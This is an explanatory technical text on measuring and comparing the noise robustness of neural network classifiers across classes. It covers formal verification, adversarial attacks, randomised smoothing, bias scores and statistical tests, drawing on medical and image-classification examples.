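nuXmv gives the same verdict on a patient whom one pattern in six million flips and a patient whom half of all patterns flip. *A Formal Approach to Identifying the Impact of Noise on Neural Networks* therefore replaced nuXmv with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. In Storm's models each transition has a probability, and Storm calculates the total probability that the property holds. Suppose the four noise patterns of the toy network are equally likely and one of them flips the input. nuXmv would report that the property fails and return the pattern, while Storm would return a probability of 0.75 that the answer is correct.

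Naseer also used Storm to compare relative and norm-bounded noise on the leukaemia network. Even under large relative noise, the probability of a correct answer across all patients was about 0.98. If that figure is for ±20%, the highest level in the Storm test, it is consistent with the nuXmv results. At ±20%, noise can flip the classifications of three of the 32 correctly classified patients. For the average to fall to 0.98, about a fifth of the noise patterns would have to flip each of the three, so most noise would leave even these patients' classifications unchanged.

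Storm's probabilities are exact only for the noise distribution in the model. If all whole percentages are equally likely, an error of 20% is as common as an error of 1%. On most instruments, small errors are more common than large ones, so the real probability of a flip would usually be lower. The auditor should use the error distribution measured on the instrument.

### Results for the two medical networks

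Naseer's tables show, for each correctly classified test input, whether any noise within a given range can flip its classification. Adding up the entries gives these totals.

| Network | Noise range | Inputs that some noise can flip |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | ±11% | 0 of 32 |
| Leukaemia | ±20% | 3 of 32 |
| Leukaemia | ±30% | 5 of 32 |
| Leukaemia | ±40% | 8 of 32 |
| Heart disease | ±2% | 5 of 36 |
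| Heart disease | ±5% | 8 of 36 |
| Heart disease | ±8% | 10 of 36 |
| Heart disease | ±10% | 13 of 36 |

The leukaemia network has a noise tolerance of 11%, yet 24 of the 32 patients are still classified correctly at ±40% noise. The 11% figure reflects only the patient whose classification flips most easily, so an auditor should always report the tolerance of each class separately.

The published results make this partly possible for leukaemia. Only AML lost accuracy in the Storm test, so the three patients whose classification ±20% noise can flip must have AML. The noise tolerance is therefore 11% for AML but at least 20% for ALL. These three patients make up between 21% and 25% of the correctly classified AML patients, depending on how many of the 14 AML test samples the network already misclassifies without noise.

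At ±30% and ±40%, the table does not show which disease the fragile patients have. Since FANNet+ found almost no flips from ALL to AML, most of the eight fragile patients at ±40% presumably have AML. If all of them do, some noise within that range can flip more than half of the correctly classified AML patients.

The 11% figure also assumes that noise comes in whole percentages, which is why the 2019 paper calls it an estimate. If the network is linear across the allowed range of noise, the worst noise is always at a corner of that range, where every gene changes by the full percentage up or down. A search over whole percentages includes all those corners. If the range spans several linear pieces, the worst noise may fall between two whole percentages, and the search could miss a flip. nuXmv can also handle real numbers, so a search over continuous noise could show whether this happens.

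The heart disease network is far more fragile, with a tolerance below 1%. It classifies 36 of its 42 test inputs correctly, and noise of ±10% can flip 13 of those 36. Inputs flip in both directions, but more often from "no narrowing" to "narrowing", so noise is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide the disease. Naseer calls this a moderate bias and attributes it to the training data, which are split almost evenly between the classes (55% with narrowing and 45% without). Comparing two networks trained on different data is not enough to establish that cause.

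Naseer does not give the heart disease counts by class. The whole network's tolerance is below the smallest step tested, so both classes might come out as "below 1%", which would not show the gap between them. Reporting the share of each class that noise can flip at, say, ±5% would be more useful. Smaller steps, such as 0.1%, would also help.

### How far exhaustive search reaches

FANNet+ does not scale well to networks much larger than these. Naseer tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 13,305 parameters. The properties checked for these networks cover whole regions of input space instead of noise around one input. FANNet could not check them within 24 hours. FANNet+ found violations by fixing some inputs at random values and searching over the others, but this kind of search cannot prove that no violation exists.

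Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that proving robustness for networks with this type of neuron is NP-complete. In practice, any verifier that always reaches a definite answer may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Specialised verifiers nevertheless get much further than general model checkers. They calculate bounds on the network's output and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, given less than two minutes for each. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 80% of 200 problems, given 100 seconds for each.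 That set leaves out images that a simple method can verify, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, though some of its problems allowed a change to only a single pixel.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread a network's weights over two graphics processors and obtained a complete proof for the larger of the two image networks in that 200-problem set. They found that memory went mainly to the data the verifier keeps for each neuron while it splits cases, not to the weights.

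Unresolved images make it harder to compare classes. Before the competition, its organisers ran α,β-CROWN on six image networks, with 10,000 test images per network and up to 1,000 seconds per image. Depending on the network, 1.3% to 14.3% of images were left unresolved. For the network with the most unresolved images, the tool proved that 60.3% of images were safe, so the true share of safe images could be from 60.3% to 74.6%. If the unresolved images are concentrated in a few classes, the uncertainty for those classes will be even greater. An auditor should report how many images are unresolved in each class.

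These verifiers usually analyse the network as a mathematical function, while a computer runs it with rounded numbers. Some tools check the program itself, rounding included, but they can only handle much smaller networks. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the limit for the best of them is about 64 to 512 neurons. The leukaemia network, with 20 hidden neurons, is well below that size.

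Verifiers can also be wrong. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall and had no such errors. Naseer found the same problem in two older verifiers, Reluplex and Marabou. Both reported that one ACAS Xu network was safe, but FANNet+ found a violation, which Naseer confirmed was real.

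Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but confidence that no counterexample exists depends on the reliability of the search tool. The auditor should therefore confirm such results with a second method where possible. For the leukaemia network at ±11%, a short program could try all 6.4 million whole-percent noise patterns in about a second per patient.

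## Estimating noise tolerance in large networks

Most image classifiers are too large for an auditor to calculate exactly how much noise each input can withstand, but the auditor can bound the distance from each input to the decision boundary. The usual tools are adversarial attacks, randomised smoothing and verifiers, which give different kinds of bounds.

| Result | What it proves | About which classifier |
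|---|---|---|
| An attack flips the input | The boundary is no farther away than the change it made | The original |
| An attack fails | Nothing | None |
| Smoothing gives a radius r | Very probably, no L2 noise smaller than r changes the answer | A smoothed copy |
| A verifier proves one noise size safe and finds a flip at a larger one | The noise tolerance lies between the two sizes | The original |

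### Upper bounds from attacks

An adversarial attack is an optimisation that looks for a small input change that causes a wrong answer. The DeepFool attack treats the classifier as if it were linear near the input. Let m be the lead of the correct output over the wrong one, and let g be its gradient, the list of rates at which the lead changes with each input value. If the classifier really is linear, the L2 distance to the boundary is

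d = m / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the L2 length of the gradient. With a lead of 2 and a gradient of (3, 4), the length is 5 and the boundary is 0.4 away. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so DeepFool takes the step, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the answer changes. If there are several wrong classes, it heads for whichever boundary looks nearest at each step.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change to the input plus a penalty that applies while the classification stays correct. It tries several weights for the penalty and keeps the smallest change that flips the classification. This takes longer than DeepFool but often finds a smaller change, which gives a tighter bound.

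### Lower bounds from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier out of the old one. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to an input many times, runs the original classifier on all the noisy copies and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose that answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same within an L2 distance of

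r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, note that in practice p_B is set to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, an answer that 90% of noisy copies share has a radius of 0.32, and one that 99% share has a radius of 0.58.

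The auditor has to estimate p_A from a finite number of copies, so the radius is very likely, but not certain, to be correct. The number of copies also limits how large the radius can be. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the auditor can be 99.9% sure that p_A is above 99.3%, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 3.8σ. Two classes that both reach the limit will look equally tolerant even if one tolerates more noise.

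More seriously, the radius applies only to the smoothed copy. The original network may have a boundary very close to the input that disappears when the network's answers are averaged.

### Brackets from a verifier

Each verifier query tests whether a single noise size is safe, and repeated queries can narrow down an input's tolerance. If the verifier proves that noise of 0.10 is safe and finds a flip at 0.20, the next query is at 0.15. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, ran two queries at a time because one result can make the other query unnecessary. Proving the larger size safe also proves the smaller one safe, and a flip found at the smaller size is also possible at the larger one.

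They tested 12 small networks that classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using L∞ noise in steps of 0.002. On the training images, each search averaged about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time. At that rate, auditing 100 images in each of ten classes would take about 3,500 processor hours. Errors and time limits left a wider bracket than planned in 61 of 2,301 searches. Complete verification required too much computation to give dependable results for the convolutional networks that classified CIFAR-10 images and traffic signs.

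Faster tools will help somewhat. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, verified inputs in small groups instead of one by one, which was on average 2.3 times faster and up to 4.1 times.

An auditor can also combine a verifier with an attack to compare classes without knowing any exact tolerance. Suppose an attack with noise of size 0.5 flips 60% of the correctly classified images of class A, so at most 40% are safe at that size. If a verifier proves that at least 55% of the correctly classified images of class B are safe at the same size, A is the more fragile class in this sample, regardless of whether the unresolved images are safe. Smoothing cannot supply the lower bound because its radius applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

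### An audit of 151 groups

Nanda and colleagues used attacks and smoothing to audit five standard image networks: AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and SqueezeNet. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (whose 100 classes are also grouped into 20 "superclasses") and two collections of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. For the face photographs, the networks predicted the person's age group.

This gave 151 groups to compare. Of these, 130 are CIFAR classes and superclasses, and the rest are age, gender or race groups in the face datasets. For each group, Nanda and colleagues calculated a score whose sign shows whether the group is more or less robust than the other images.

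They first checked their estimates on logistic regression, a linear classifier for which they could calculate every distance exactly. Each attack gave the same sign as the exact calculation for 125 of the 151 groups (83%), and smoothing did so for 101 (67%). Random guessing would match the sign for about 75 groups.

The attacks should have done better, because DeepFool's formula is exact for a linear classifier and should match the true distance almost perfectly. A tiny error can change the sign for a group near the average, but DeepFool's scores differed from the exact ones by 0.17 on average, which is not tiny. Perhaps the two calculations handled the images differently. For example, one may have allowed pixel values outside the normal range. Until someone explains the 26 mismatches, the 83% figure is better evidence about this comparison than about how well attacks work on deep networks.

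The five deep networks gave 755 comparisons (151 groups in each), but there were no exact distances to check the estimates against. The two attacks gave the same sign in 708 comparisons (94%). Smoothing matched the attacks much less often, at a rate that depended on the data.

| Images | Smoothing agrees with DeepFool | Smoothing agrees with Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Adience | 83% | 80% |
| UTKFace | 74% | 73% |
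| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 66% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 54% |

On CIFAR-100, smoothing and attacks agreed little more often than chance. Nanda and colleagues advise against giving this comparison much weight, because smoothing changes the network before measuring it.

The findings on UTKFace were more consistent. People aged 40 to 60 and people labelled "black" were less robust in every network, while children up to 15 and people labelled "asian" were more robust. The results for people aged 15 to 25 and over 60 varied from network to network. Even when the direction was consistent, the size of the gap differed a lot, so both the data and the network seem to matter.

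Some of these gaps may reflect differences in accuracy. The networks predicted the right age group for only 66% to 71% of UTKFace photographs, and the score counts a misclassified photograph as unsafe at every distance. Nanda and colleagues also consider predicting age from faces a flawed task and used it only to illustrate the problem.

*How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (Dooley, 2022) reports that, on images with simulated natural noise, commercial face detection systems made more errors on people who were older, had darker skin, looked masculine or were dimly lit. This is direct evidence about noise that a camera might produce, whereas the UTKFace distances concern the worst possible noise.

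### What pre-training changed

Nanda and colleagues took the five standard networks, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained them further on each dataset. After one pass through the new training data, the sign of the score matched its final sign in 637 of 755 cases with DeepFool and 621 with Carlini-Wagner. Halfway through training, it matched in 671 and 665 cases.

A smaller network trained from scratch on UTKFace showed almost no bias after its first pass through the data, when its answers were still close to guesses. Nanda and colleagues concluded that pre-trained networks start with biases that can persist through later training.

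The early bias in the pre-trained networks is clear, but the comparison does not show that pre-training made the final bias worse. The network trained from scratch was still performing near chance at that stage, so it could hardly have developed a bias, and it also had a different design. A better test would be to train the same design with and without ImageNet pre-training and compare the bias at the end of training.

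### Attacks that fail more often on one class

An attack can overestimate how far images are from the decision boundary, and if it does so more for one class than another, equally robust classes can look different. Suppose every image in classes A and B is 0.40 from the boundary. If the attack finds changes of size 0.42 for A but 0.60 for B, an auditor considering noise of size 0.50 would conclude that all of A is fragile and all of B is safe. Nanda and colleagues concede that attack bounds "need not yield similar behavior" to the exact distances.

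This could easily happen in practice. When a network is extremely confident about an image, small changes to the image barely affect its output probabilities, and rounding can reduce the gradient to zero. An attack that relies on those probabilities then can't tell which way to change the image. If the network is more confident about ships than about cats, the attack will fail more often on ships and make them look more robust than they are. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner normally avoid this problem by using the network's raw outputs, but if the decision boundary is strongly curved, they can still find a distant flip and miss a nearer one.

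Agreement between the two attacks does not rule this out, because both follow gradients and may err on the same images. The auditor should run several attacks from different random starting points and keep the smallest successful change for each image. Verifying a small sample from every class is also worthwhile. The verification must use the same norm as the attacks. If attack distances are 10% above the verified tolerance in one class and 50% above it in another, the attacks cannot rank those classes reliably.

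### How smoothing changes the classes

Randomised smoothing can create a robustness gap between classes that the original network does not have. Noise with standard deviation σ moves an input with d dimensions by about σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.25, that is about 14 units. If the region belonging to a class is a ball with a radius of 10, nearly all the noisy copies land outside it, even when the image is at the centre. The smoothed classifier then assigns the whole region to the surrounding class.

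Mohapatra and colleagues prove that any bounded region shrinks once σ is large enough, and that a ball eventually vanishes. They also find large gaps between real classes. The following results are for CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy images, using the same σ for training and smoothing.

| σ | Accuracy on worst class | Accuracy on best class | Average radius of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
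| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 |

The average radius triples while the worst class loses more than two thirds of its accuracy. An average over only correctly classified images can hide this loss because it excludes the images that smoothing causes the network to misclassify.

Networks trained without noisy images perform much worse. With σ = 0.25, at least eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had 0% accuracy, although the best class reached 72%. On ImageNet, accuracy on the median class fell from 78% to 10%. Nanda and colleagues smoothed the same kinds of networks they attacked, so this effect may explain some of the poor agreement between their methods.

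Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies of each image instead of one narrowed the gap somewhat, but training on 50 widened it. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls the gap "a serious fairness issue" that must be solved before smoothing is fully ready for practical use.

If the hospital or company will use the smoothed classifier, the shrunken classes are a real defect of the product, and the audit should measure them. But an auditor who wants to know about the original network should prefer attacks and, where possible, a verifier.

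### Verified tolerance, class by class

The best evidence that gaps between classes are not just the result of failed attacks comes from small networks. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024) used a verifier to find upper and lower bounds on the L∞ tolerance of MNIST images in three networks. The sample had 100 test and 100 training images of each digit, minus any that a network misclassified. About 2% of cases ran into time or memory limits.

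An auditor who knows the noise tolerance of every image can compare networks or classes at any noise size. The result can depend heavily on the size chosen. At 0.012, two of the three networks were almost equally robust, with 94.8% and 93.9% of images safe. At 0.04, the first of these was far behind the second, with 40.4% of images safe compared with 71.9%.

Bosman and colleagues compared digits using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions. One network had very even accuracy across digits, from 96.8% to 99.0%, but 33 of its 45 pairs of digits had significantly different tolerances on the test images. In the other two networks, 36 and 38 pairs did. If tolerance did not differ between digits, the test would flag only two or three pairs per network.

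The pairs that did not differ significantly may still differ a little, since a small gap is easy to miss with fewer than 100 images per digit. The networks are also small and the task is easy. But the result shows that classes with nearly equal accuracy can have unequal noise tolerance when the distances come from a verifier rather than an attack.

The choice of network also changes which digits are vulnerable to noise. On the test images, every digit had a significantly different noise tolerance in each of the three networks. One network could tolerate more noise than another on some digits and less on others, so a buyer who cares most about one class should compare networks on that class.

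The verifier can also search for flips to one particular wrong answer. Bosman and colleagues did this for the digit 9, measuring how much noise it took for each image to be classified as a 0, a 1 and so on. Of the 108 pairs of wrong answers they could compare across the three networks, 92 differed significantly in the noise required on test images. For a classifier that chooses between several diseases, this search would show how easily noise changes the diagnosis from a dangerous disease to a harmless one, which a single tolerance for the class does not show.

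### Images at equal distances

*Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* raises another objection to relying on distance. It found that images at similar distances from the boundary took different numbers of attack steps to flip. The paper attributes this to the attack often following a curved path, so an image close to the boundary may still take many steps to flip.

However, the distances in that experiment were estimated using adversarial attacks. Two images with the same estimate may have different true distances, which would account for some of the scatter.

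The same work suggests another measure, based on how much the classifier relies on fine detail. Detail is removed from an image in stages, finest first, until the classifier's answer changes. An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 needed about nine bands of fine detail on average to keep its original answer for images in the most vulnerable class, compared with about one for images in the least vulnerable class.

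Those two classes also differed greatly under attack. Accuracy fell from 48.3% to 16.4% in the vulnerable class and from 92.5% to 64.8% in the sturdy one, so the attack flipped about 66% of the correctly classified images in the first class but only 30% in the second. Reliance on fine detail could be a useful warning sign when the expected noise affects fine detail, as blur and sensor noise do. However, a comparison of only two classes is too little evidence for using it in place of distance.

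### Newer classifiers

*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) reports that image networks still show large differences in robust accuracy between classes, and that the pattern of these differences can change between training and test images. An audit should therefore use images that the network did not train on.

Shah and colleagues included five adversarially trained ImageNet networks in their 2026 audit. Their method, which needs no attack, multiplies the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the strongest wrong answer by √(π/2), or about 1.25, and treats the result as a lower bound on the L2 distance to the boundary. A misclassified image scores zero. The same class had the lowest score in three of the five networks, and in two networks the lowest class score was 0.000.

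That interpretation is doubtful for an ordinary network. The method divides the raw outputs by a constant called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. This division never changes which output is largest, so it can't move the decision boundary. But lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised the average score of the best ImageNet network from 0.545 to 0.800. At temperatures close to zero, every correctly classified image would score 1.25, even images right next to the boundary.

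The scores are better understood as a mixture of accuracy and confidence. If a class scores 0.000, the network may get it wrong almost every time, even without noise. The CIFAR-10 result is better supported, because Benz and colleagues also found that cat was the most vulnerable class when they used attacks.

Recent evidence also comes from zero-shot classifiers, which use descriptions to recognise classes absent from their training images. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) attacked several of them. In one classifier, training on a class did not protect that class from a moderate attack. Accuracy fell to almost 0% on the classes the classifier had trained on, but was still 37.4% on new classes in a collection of animal photographs. Different starting accuracies cannot explain this gap, because the attack flipped nearly every image that the classifier had got right in the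 familiar classes, but left at least 37.4% of its correct answers in the new ones.

The question is much less settled for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests them in 133 settings, made up of 42 kinds of image corruption at three severities and seven other changes. It mainly measures how much accuracy drops in each setting, including the worst drop and the share of settings that cause a severe one. These measures can show that a model loses a lot of accuracy under a certain kind of blur, but a small average drop could still hide a large drop for one class. An auditor would have to break the results down by class to detect this. The same is true for vision transformers, which differ in design from the convolutional networks in most of these audits.

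## Turning counterexamples into a bias score

A search for counterexamples shows which inputs noise can flip, and attacks or verifiers estimate each input's distance to the decision boundary. To compare classes, an auditor has to reduce these results to a few numbers. Published scores are calculated in different ways, so which class appears more fragile can depend on the score used.

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 20 inputs of class A and 12 of class B without noise. Noise within the chosen bound can flip one of the 20 and four of the 12, so the flip rates are 5% and 33%. This example is about the size of the leukaemia test, where the network classified 32 patients correctly.

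### The largest gap in flip ratios

Naseer's group uses a score called B_R. For each class i, let R_i be the number of inputs that flip divided by the number that don't. With L classes, the score is

B_R = the largest value, over all classes i, of | R_i − (sum of R_j over the other classes) / (L − 1) |

In the example, R_A is 1/19 = 0.053 and R_B is 4/8 = 0.5, so B_R is 0.447. A score of zero means every class has the same ratio.

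The group defines R_i as the ratio of misclassified to correctly classified inputs, and the misclassified inputs could include some that the network gets wrong even without noise. If class B had two of these, counting them would raise R_B to 6/8 and B_R to 0.697. Leaving them out is better because they don't measure tolerance to noise.

The ratio causes trouble when many inputs flip. If all 12 inputs of class B flip, R_B is 12/0 and the score is undefined. The first flip raises R_B by only 0.09, but the eleventh raises it from 5 to 11. A given score is also hard to interpret, because different pairs of flip rates can produce it. A B_R of 0.22, about what the group reported for leukaemia before rebalancing the training data, could come from flip rates of 0% and 18%, or from 44% and 50%.

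B_R also doesn't show which class is fragile, or whether the score comes from one weak class or one unusually strong class. Suppose noise flips a third of the inputs in two classes and none in a third class. The ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and B_R is 0.5 because of the class that never flips. If noise instead flipped a third of the inputs in only one class and none in the other two, B_R would again be 0.5.

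### The gap in the share of safe inputs

Nanda and colleagues compare shares instead of ratios. For a group P and a distance τ, their score is

RB(P, τ) = | Pr(d(x) > τ, given that x is in P and correctly classified) − Pr(d(x) > τ, given that x is not in P and correctly classified) |

With τ set to the noise bound in the example, 95% of A and 66.7% of B are safe, so RB is 28.3 percentage points. This score still works when a whole class flips, and errors made without noise don't affect it.

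The absolute value again hides which class is less robust. The less robust class can change with τ, as it does for the two normally distributed classes with the boundary at 2. The auditor should keep the sign of the difference and plot the share of safe inputs in each class against τ.

### Areas under the curves

To avoid choosing a single τ, Nanda and colleagues also define a score σ(P) that covers all distances. It uses the curve Î_P(τ), the share of all inputs in P that the classifier gets right and that lie farther than τ from the boundary. The idea is

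σ(P) = (area under the curve of P − area under the curve of the other groups) / area under the curve of the other groups

A negative score means that P is less robust than the rest.

Their written formula adds up the curves of the other groups, but it should take their mean. If ten classes each have an area of 1, the other nine add up to 9, so every class scores (1 − 9)/9 = −0.89 and looks fragile. In one plot caption, they call the same kind of sum a mean. They also report positive scores for groups such as children up to 15, which would be very unlikely with a sum.

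The auditor must also say whether the mean over the other groups weights each group or each input equally. Suppose P has an area of 0.8, a group of 900 inputs has an area of 1.0 and a group of 100 inputs has an area of 0.2. If both other groups count equally, their mean is 0.6 and σ(P) is +0.33, which makes P more robust than the rest. If every input counts equally, the mean is 0.92 and σ(P) is −0.13, which makes P less robust.

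Errors on clean inputs also lower a group's score, because the curve's denominator includes every input in the group. Suppose two classes have clean accuracies of 95% and 75%, and every correctly classified input in both is exactly 1 unit from the boundary. Their noise tolerance is identical, but the less accurate class scores (0.75 − 0.95)/0.95 = −0.21. Dividing by the number of correctly classified inputs instead would fix this.

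Even after that repair, σ(P) has a deeper problem because it brings back the average distance, which Nanda and colleagues had set aside for noise and attacks. An input at distance d is safe for every τ below d, so it adds d to the total area. The area under the curve therefore equals the group's clean accuracy multiplied by the average distance of its correctly classified inputs.

For the two normal classes with the boundary at 2, the areas are 2.01 for A and 2.17 for B. σ(B) is therefore +0.08, so B appears slightly more robust even though small noise flips a larger share of its inputs. For an auditor who has a realistic noise bound, the gap in safe inputs at that bound is more useful than σ(P).

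### Worst-class robust accuracy

Worst-class robust accuracy is the lowest robust accuracy of any class. Bosman and colleagues call a class's robust accuracy "robust recall" when it covers all noise within a bound. They exclude misclassified images from their distance distributions but note that the robust recall calculation must include them.

Suppose the classifier in the example makes no clean errors on class A and two on class B. Robust accuracy is then 19/20 = 95% for A and 8/14 = 57% for B, so the worst-class figure is 57%. For any class,

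robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − flip rate)

For B this is 86% × 67% = 57%. Reporting both factors shows how much of the loss comes from noise. Accuracy can differ widely between classes even before noise is added. In one of the three digit networks that Bosman and colleagues tested, clean accuracy on test images ranged from 82.9% for the digit 8 to 99.7% for the digit 1.

This score is useful because it shows how poorly the classifier can perform on a class. But it doesn't measure bias on its own, because a classifier with 57% robust accuracy on every class would get the same score.

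### Counting noise patterns instead of inputs

Some comparisons count the noise patterns that cause flips rather than the inputs that flip. In Naseer's plots of counterexamples, each point is one noise pattern, and Naseer treats an unequal number of points from the two classes as a sign of bias.

One fragile input can dominate such a count. Suppose a five-minute search finds 600 patterns for the single fragile input of class A and 50 for each of the four fragile inputs of class B. A then has 600 patterns and B has 200, so A looks three times as fragile even though its flip rate is lower. The 600 may only reflect how quickly the solver found solutions for that input, since it returns patterns in its own order until time runs out. The 800 patterns also come from only five inputs, so they are not independent, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will make the result look far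 more certain than it is.

The leukaemia result holds despite this objection because nearly all the patterns flip AML to ALL, and the separate test with Storm showed bias in the same direction. The heart disease result is less certain because a few very fragile patients could account for the larger number of flips in one direction.

When the auditor can try every noise pattern, they can find the share of patterns that flips each input, then average those shares within each class. This gives every input in the class equal weight. If all patterns are equally likely, the average is the probability that noise flips a randomly chosen input of that class.

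### Checking whether the gap could be chance

A proof establishes with certainty that noise can flip one tested input but not another. However, a small test set provides only weak statistical evidence about whether the same gap would appear in new inputs.

Fisher's exact test suits the example. It asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if class made no difference to which inputs flip. There are 201,376 ways to choose five flipped inputs from 32. Exactly one of the five belongs to class A in 9,900 of them, and none does in 792. No split in the opposite direction is as improbable as the observed one, so

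p = (9,900 + 792) / 201,376 = 0.053

The gap between flip rates of 5% for A and 33% for B could be due to chance, which would produce a split this uneven about once in 19 tries (p ≈ 0.05). The exact 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.1% to 24.9% for A and from 9.9% to 65.1% for B. With twice as many inputs and the same flip rates, p would fall to 0.004.

The leukaemia evidence has the same weakness. At ±20% noise, the classifications of three patients can flip, and all three have AML. The p-value lies between 0.044 and 0.073, depending on how many of the two patients misclassified without noise have AML. The eight fragile patients at ±40% noise would be much stronger evidence. If all eight have AML, p is below 0.001, and if one has ALL, it is about 0.01 or less. Publishing the diagnosis next to each patient's result would show which of these values apply.

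Distances make it possible to test for bias without choosing a single noise bound. For two classes, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that Bosman and colleagues used is based on the largest value of RB over all τ. With about 95 images per digit, that value must reach roughly 20 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. With 20 inputs in one class and 12 in the other, it must reach about 50 points, so a non-significant result in a study as small as the leukaemia one doesn't rule out a large bias.

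Testing many classes makes a large gap more likely by chance. Suppose noise truly flips 20% of the inputs in each of ten classes, and the auditor tests 20 inputs per class. There is a 60% chance that at least one class will show seven or more flips, a rate of 35% or higher. B_R and worst-class robust accuracy both depend on the most extreme classes, so they tend to exaggerate differences in small samples.

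A permutation test takes this into account. The auditor shuffles the class labels among the tested inputs thousands of times and recalculates the score after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a score at least as high as the original. For B_R in the two-class example, this gives the same 0.053 as Fisher's test. The auditor should choose the score and the noise bound before looking at the results, because trying several and keeping the most striking result would make the p-value too low.

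### False counterexamples

In a false counterexample, the noise makes the input actually look like another class, as when speckle turns a handwritten 5 into an 8. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often the verifier α,β-CROWN returns such counterexamples.

In their definition, an expert gives each image a set of acceptable labels. A counterexample is false if the network's label for the altered image is in that image's set. Checking thousands of images by hand would take too long, so they used a group of other classifiers in place of the expert. A label was acceptable if at least three of nine classifiers chose it on MNIST, or at least four of 13 on CIFAR-10.

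Adding up their counts gives 190 false counterexamples out of 3,320 on MNIST (5.7%) and 75 out of 2,231 on CIFAR-10 (3.4%). The paper's figures of 6.9% and 1.95% match only the first network tested on each dataset.

The group of classifiers that stood in for experts missed most of the false counterexamples. Afzal and colleagues checked the counterexamples for one network per dataset by hand. On MNIST, 79 of 695 were false (11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%). The classifiers had missed 44 of these and had also wrongly dismissed 13 genuine errors. On CIFAR-10, 35 of 615 were false, and the classifiers had missed 27 of them.

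An image with a false counterexample may still be unsafe, because other noise within the same bound may cause a genuine error. Afzal and colleagues repeated the search on the MNIST network, this time ignoring flips to any label that the group of classifiers accepted for the original image. The share of false counterexamples, again judged by hand, dropped to 3.2%, but the number of images with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682, out of 993. False counterexamples therefore had little effect on this network's overall flip rate.

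False counterexamples could still distort a comparison between classes, since some digits resemble others more closely. If noise appears to flip 30% of one class and 20% of another, but 12 of those 30 percentage points come from images with only false counterexamples and the second class has no such images, the real rates are 18% and 20%, which reverses the order. Afzal and colleagues report totals for each network, not for each digit, so the size of this effect is unknown.

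Excusing flips automatically can also hide bias. If most classifiers confuse cats with dogs, a check based on a group of them will count "dog" as an acceptable label for many cat images, and so excuse errors that come from a shared weakness. The auditor should have people judge a random sample of counterexamples from every class, without telling them the network's prediction.

*From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) describes other rules for excusing flips. One ignores counterexamples on which the network has low confidence. With a confidence threshold of 80%, some images pass that would fail an ordinary robustness test. Another lets the user list acceptable confusions. In one example list, a 7 may become a 1, 2 or 9, but a 6 may not become anything else. The digit 6 would then tend to look more fragile than 7 even if the network treated both alike. An auditor who uses such a rule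 should also report the flip rates without it.

An altered picture of a 0 may have become a picture of a 6, in which case the network's new answer is right. This mostly doesn't apply to the leukaemia network, because a patient with AML still has AML however badly the instrument measures the genes. If realistic noise makes the readings look typical of ALL, a diagnosis of ALL is still wrong. No classifier could reliably separate the two diseases from those readings, so the remedy may be better measurements or more genes.

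### Unresolved inputs and repeated training

Unresolved inputs can change both the flip rates and the outcome of a statistical test. In the two-class example, suppose two of the 19 class A inputs that seemed safe were actually unresolved. If both can flip, the rate for A rises from 5% to 15% and the p-value rises from 0.05 to 0.38.

Training also involves chance, because networks usually start from random weights. Naseer trained ten networks on the full leukaemia data and found that more noise reduced accuracy on AML but not on ALL. The direction of the bias is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one training run. All ten networks used the same patients, though, so the result does not make up for the small number of patients.

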